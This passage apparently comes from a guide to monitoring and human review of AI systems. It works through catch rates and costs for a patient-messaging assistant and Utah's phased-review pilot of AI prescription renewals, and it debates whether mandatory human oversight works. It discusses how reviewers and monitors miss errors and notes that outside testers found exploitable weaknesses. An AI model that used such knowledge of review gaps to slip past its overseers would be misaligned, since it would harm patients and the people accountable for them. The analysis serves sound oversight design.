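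A system can belong in several rows. The patient service needs the methods in the first two rows to catch wrong addresses and missed strokes, and those in the last row to catch unequal advice.

### When no monitoring is enough

If the medical director will accept at most one dangerous reply a month, the whole process has to catch 95% of the 20 dangerous drafts. When clinicians catch half of the dangerous drafts they read, 12 would still go out if they read only flagged drafts, and ten if they read everything. The service has no evidence that its methods can reach 95%, so it has to reduce the number of dangerous drafts the assistant writes.

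It could do this by narrowing the assistant's use. Suppose 5% of messages mention a symptom on the emergency list, and the replies to them account for 15 of the 20 dangerous drafts. If each reply takes $5 worth of a clinician's time, having clinicians answer these 5,000 messages would cost $25,000 a month. The assistant would then write about five dangerous drafts a month, and with the flagged-draft review about three would go out, which is a large improvement but still above the director's limit. The clinicians would also make some mistakes, and the symptom filter would miss patients who describe a heart attack in unusual words.

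An organisation should also consider whether to use the system at all. If writing a reply costs $5 and checking a draft costs $4, reading every draft saves only $100,000 a month compared with writing all the replies. The ten dangerous drafts that clinicians would miss cost $500,000. The assistant would therefore be worth using under full review only if clinicians working without it would send more than eight dangerous replies a month. The service can't know this without measuring how often its clinicians send dangerous replies unaided, which few organisations seem to do before they start monitoring the AI.

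For agents, narrowing usually means removing permissions. An agent that can't issue refunds needs no monitor for wrong refunds. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend that a system refuse to act by default if it can't tell whether an instruction came from someone with authority. Refusing also causes problems, but they are usually smaller and easier to reverse than an unauthorised payment.

### Reducing review as evidence accumulates

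Full review is expensive, so most organisations will want to reduce it once a system seems reliable. Baudin describes a similar practice in lean manufacturing, where factories inspect every unit from a new or untrusted supplier but accept a trusted supplier's shipments without inspection.

Staff can begin by reviewing every output of an AI system before it is used, then review every output soon after use, and finally review only a sample. Moving from the first stage to the second leaves staff reading the same number of outputs, but they can no longer stop an error before the output is used. This move therefore needs stronger evidence than a change that only reduces the workload.

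A successful demonstration is poor evidence for reducing review. Ahuja tested 72 combinations of models, tasks and set-ups. In 57 of them, the system got at least one case entirely right, but only 32 met a stricter standard for accuracy, consistency, citations and stated confidence over repeated runs. A firm also needs evidence from each kind of task. One model was right 93% of the time overall but only 32% of the time when it had to reconcile account balances. A firm that reduced review because of the overall figure would have checked far too little of the reconciliation work.

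A run of error-free reviews is better evidence, but it has to be very long to rule out rare errors. If the patient service's clinicians catch half of the dangerous drafts, reading a group of drafts is not worth the cost when fewer than 1 in 6,250 are dangerous. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is that low, perfect reviewers would need to read about 18,700 drafts without finding a dangerous one. Reviewers who catch half would need to read twice as many, at a cost of about $150,000. The service could afford this once, but not for every kind of message, so it will usually need other evidence as well, such as a high catch rate for seeded errors or the low risk of harm from a reply about parking.

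### Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals

Utah has applied this kind of staged review to a medical system. Doctronic, a health technology company, uses AI to decide whether patients can renew existing prescriptions. State law normally reserves this decision for licensed clinicians, but Utah can suspend some rules for a trial. The signed contract, which the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy published as *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), lets the system renew prescriptions for 12 months.

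The system first verifies the patient's identity and prescription. It then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in health, and either approves the renewal or refers the case to a physician. It can't start a new treatment, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. The contract sets out three phases of review:

| Phase | Patients | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
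| One | First 250 | Every decision, before the prescription reaches the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month, with a quarterly analysis of cases referred to physicians |

Other accounts differ. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* describes physicians reviewing the first 250 prescriptions in each medication class, which would provide much more evidence than reviewing 250 patients in total. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check only 10% of cases in the second phase. The contract is more authoritative than either article unless the parties have amended it.

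Suppose each patient makes one request, and physicians find no errors in the first 250. By the rule of three, the true error rate could still be as high as 1.2%. If physicians notice only half of the errors, that limit doubles to 2.4%. If physicians catch every error and find none in the next 1,000 patients either, the limit falls to 0.24%. A dangerous mistake that occurs in 1 in 5,000 decisions would still have a 78% chance of affecting none of the 1,250 patients.

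There is even less evidence about individual drugs. Fierce Healthcare counts 191 drugs in the programme, so 250 patients would provide slightly more than one case per drug on average. A particular mistake with a blood thinner could easily not come up before physicians stopped reviewing decisions in advance.

### What the pilot has found so far

In the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases. Physicians agreed with 91% of these recommendations and asked for more information about the other 9%. A second physician then reviewed the disputed cases, and the share of recommendations that at least one physician considered appropriate rose to 97%. This second review could only raise the share, because it excluded cases where the first physician had agreed. As with AI judges, a random sample of agreements would also need a second review.

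The results come from Doctronic's own physicians, and Fierce Healthcare notes that the sample was small. If the 97% came from 180 recommendations, for example, the 95% interval for the share that neither physician supported would be about 1% to 6%. An unsupported renewal isn't necessarily dangerous. According to the state's update, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, after about three months Doctronic had rated none of the disagreements it reported as worse than "minor-to-moderate risk". Neither the company nor the public had reported a serious incident, but outside testers had found potential weaknesses that someone could exploit.

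The system referred the remaining 28% of cases to a physician, and physicians considered 31% of these referrals too cautious. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could adjust the system to approve more renewals. This would save physicians time, but the system might also approve more renewals that it shouldn't. The earlier agreement figures would be weak evidence about the adjusted system's performance.

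In April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. One of its concerns was that patients who keep renewing medicines without an assessment may stay on outdated or suboptimal treatment for months or years. Reviewing individual decisions could miss this harm because it accumulates over time, and a physician who reviews one renewal may reasonably approve it. The contract partly addresses the problem by limiting the number of renewals before a patient has to see a clinician.

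The state refused to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) argued that the pilot was already safe because physicians were still approving every renewal. The state also said the system must show consistent safety before each new phase, and that the state could change or cancel the pilot. Requiring evidence of safety is better than moving on automatically after 250 patients. However, the contract's review plan lists measures, such as the rate of agreement with physicians, without setting the level the system must reach. If officials choose the level after seeing the results, they may be tempted to accept whatever the system has achieved.

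Utah has since started more pilots. *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (HealthDay, 2026) reports that Nolla Health began prescribing acne creams and gels by AI in October 2026. Physicians review the first 100 patients' prescriptions in advance, the next 400 patients' afterwards, and then at least 10% each month. An error-free first stage would leave an upper limit of 3% on the error rate, which is weaker evidence than Doctronic's 1.2%. Accepting weaker evidence is reasonable if mistakes mostly cause redness or dry skin. A physician chosen by the licensing board will oversee the reviews of Nolla's prescriptions. Two other companies need written approval from regulators before they can reduce human oversight. The title of Stevens (2026), *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, indicates that the state has also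 brought in outside evaluators, who should have less stake in the result than a company's own physicians.

### When to restore review

An organisation that reduces review should decide beforehand what would make it increase review again. Doctronic's contract lets the state end the pilot at any time, but its review plan describes only moves towards less review. The patient service could use rules like these:

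| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| A dangerous draft reaches a patient | Read every draft of that kind before sending until staff have found and fixed the cause |
| The assistant gets a new model or new instructions | Repeat the validation tests and return to full review for the most dangerous kinds of message |
| The catch rate for seeded errors falls below a set minimum | Read more of the unflagged drafts and repair or replace the check |
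| Ordinary errors trigger a control-chart alarm | Label a larger random sample and look for the cause |
| The service adds a language or a new kind of message | Start that group at the first stage |

The second rule matters because evidence about an old version may not apply to a new one. In TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, Michelle Mello of Stanford University warns that vendors may significantly change an accepted system without the scrutiny it first received. A small wording change doesn't require the service to repeat all its testing, but someone other than the person who made the change should decide how much testing it needs.

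Restoring review also requires staff to do it. If the patient service has reassigned its 22 full-time clinicians, it can't read 100,000 drafts a month. It should keep enough staff to review the most dangerous messages and, if necessary, switch the assistant off for the rest.

### Does mandatory human review protect people?

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk systems. Gaube and colleagues describe this oversight as a way to reduce risks that technical safeguards cannot remove. People can notice a problem that nobody programmed a check for, judge whether a decision is fair, and stop a system that has failed. The Utah board similarly argued that prescription renewals require a physician's authorisation for a reason. On this view, removing the requirement would leave patients relying on a company's confidence in its own software.

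Critics reply that a person assigned to check a system may still be unable to catch its errors. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that developers tell users to check an agent's work but rarely give them the means to do it. Users have to follow long records of the agent's steps while trying to finish their own tasks, and after many requests for approval they stop reading closely. They also argue that people lose the skills they need for oversight when software does most of the work. For example, a clinician who no longer writes replies may become worse at recognising bad ones.

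If a company knows this and still makes a clinician approve 1,000 drafts in an eight-hour day, she has about 29 seconds for each. Her approval may do little for patients, but it gives the company someone to blame. Gaube and colleagues share this concern. Mitchell and colleagues would keep human oversight and recommend interfaces that help people understand what an agent is doing, deliberate pauses before important decisions, rotation of reviewers and practice to maintain their skills. The two sides therefore disagree less about whether people should oversee AI than about how often legally required oversight works. Both papers draw on earlier research, and neither tests its own proposals in a live system.

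In the third phase of Utah's contract, a clinician can be named as the prescriber on a renewal that no clinician has read. The state's licensing division has agreed not to take action against a clinician merely for being the named prescriber, provided she has no direct contact with the patient or another provider. This is fair because the clinician had no chance to prevent a mistake. The contract also makes Doctronic responsible for monitoring and leaves patients free to seek any existing legal remedy, but Mello considers it unclear how accountable the company would be if an error injured someone. A patient who sees a physician's name on the prescription may also assume that a physician made the decision.

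The first phase is better evidence for human review. Doctronic's physicians asked for more information about 9% of the recommended renewals, so they were not approving everything. It is less clear how much harm they prevented, because the second physician usually thought the renewal was appropriate.

The cost rule is one way to judge such a requirement. If clinicians in the patient service catch 60% of dangerous drafts, reading every draft averts $6 of harm for each $4 check. If they catch 5%, each check averts only 50 cents of harm, and most of the money buys only a record that someone approved the draft. Both cases comply with a law that merely requires a human reviewer. The law would protect patients more reliably if it also required organisations to measure what their reviewers catch, give reviewers enough time and let them stop the system. Until an organisation has measured what its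 reviewers catch, it has little basis for telling patients that human review makes its system safe.
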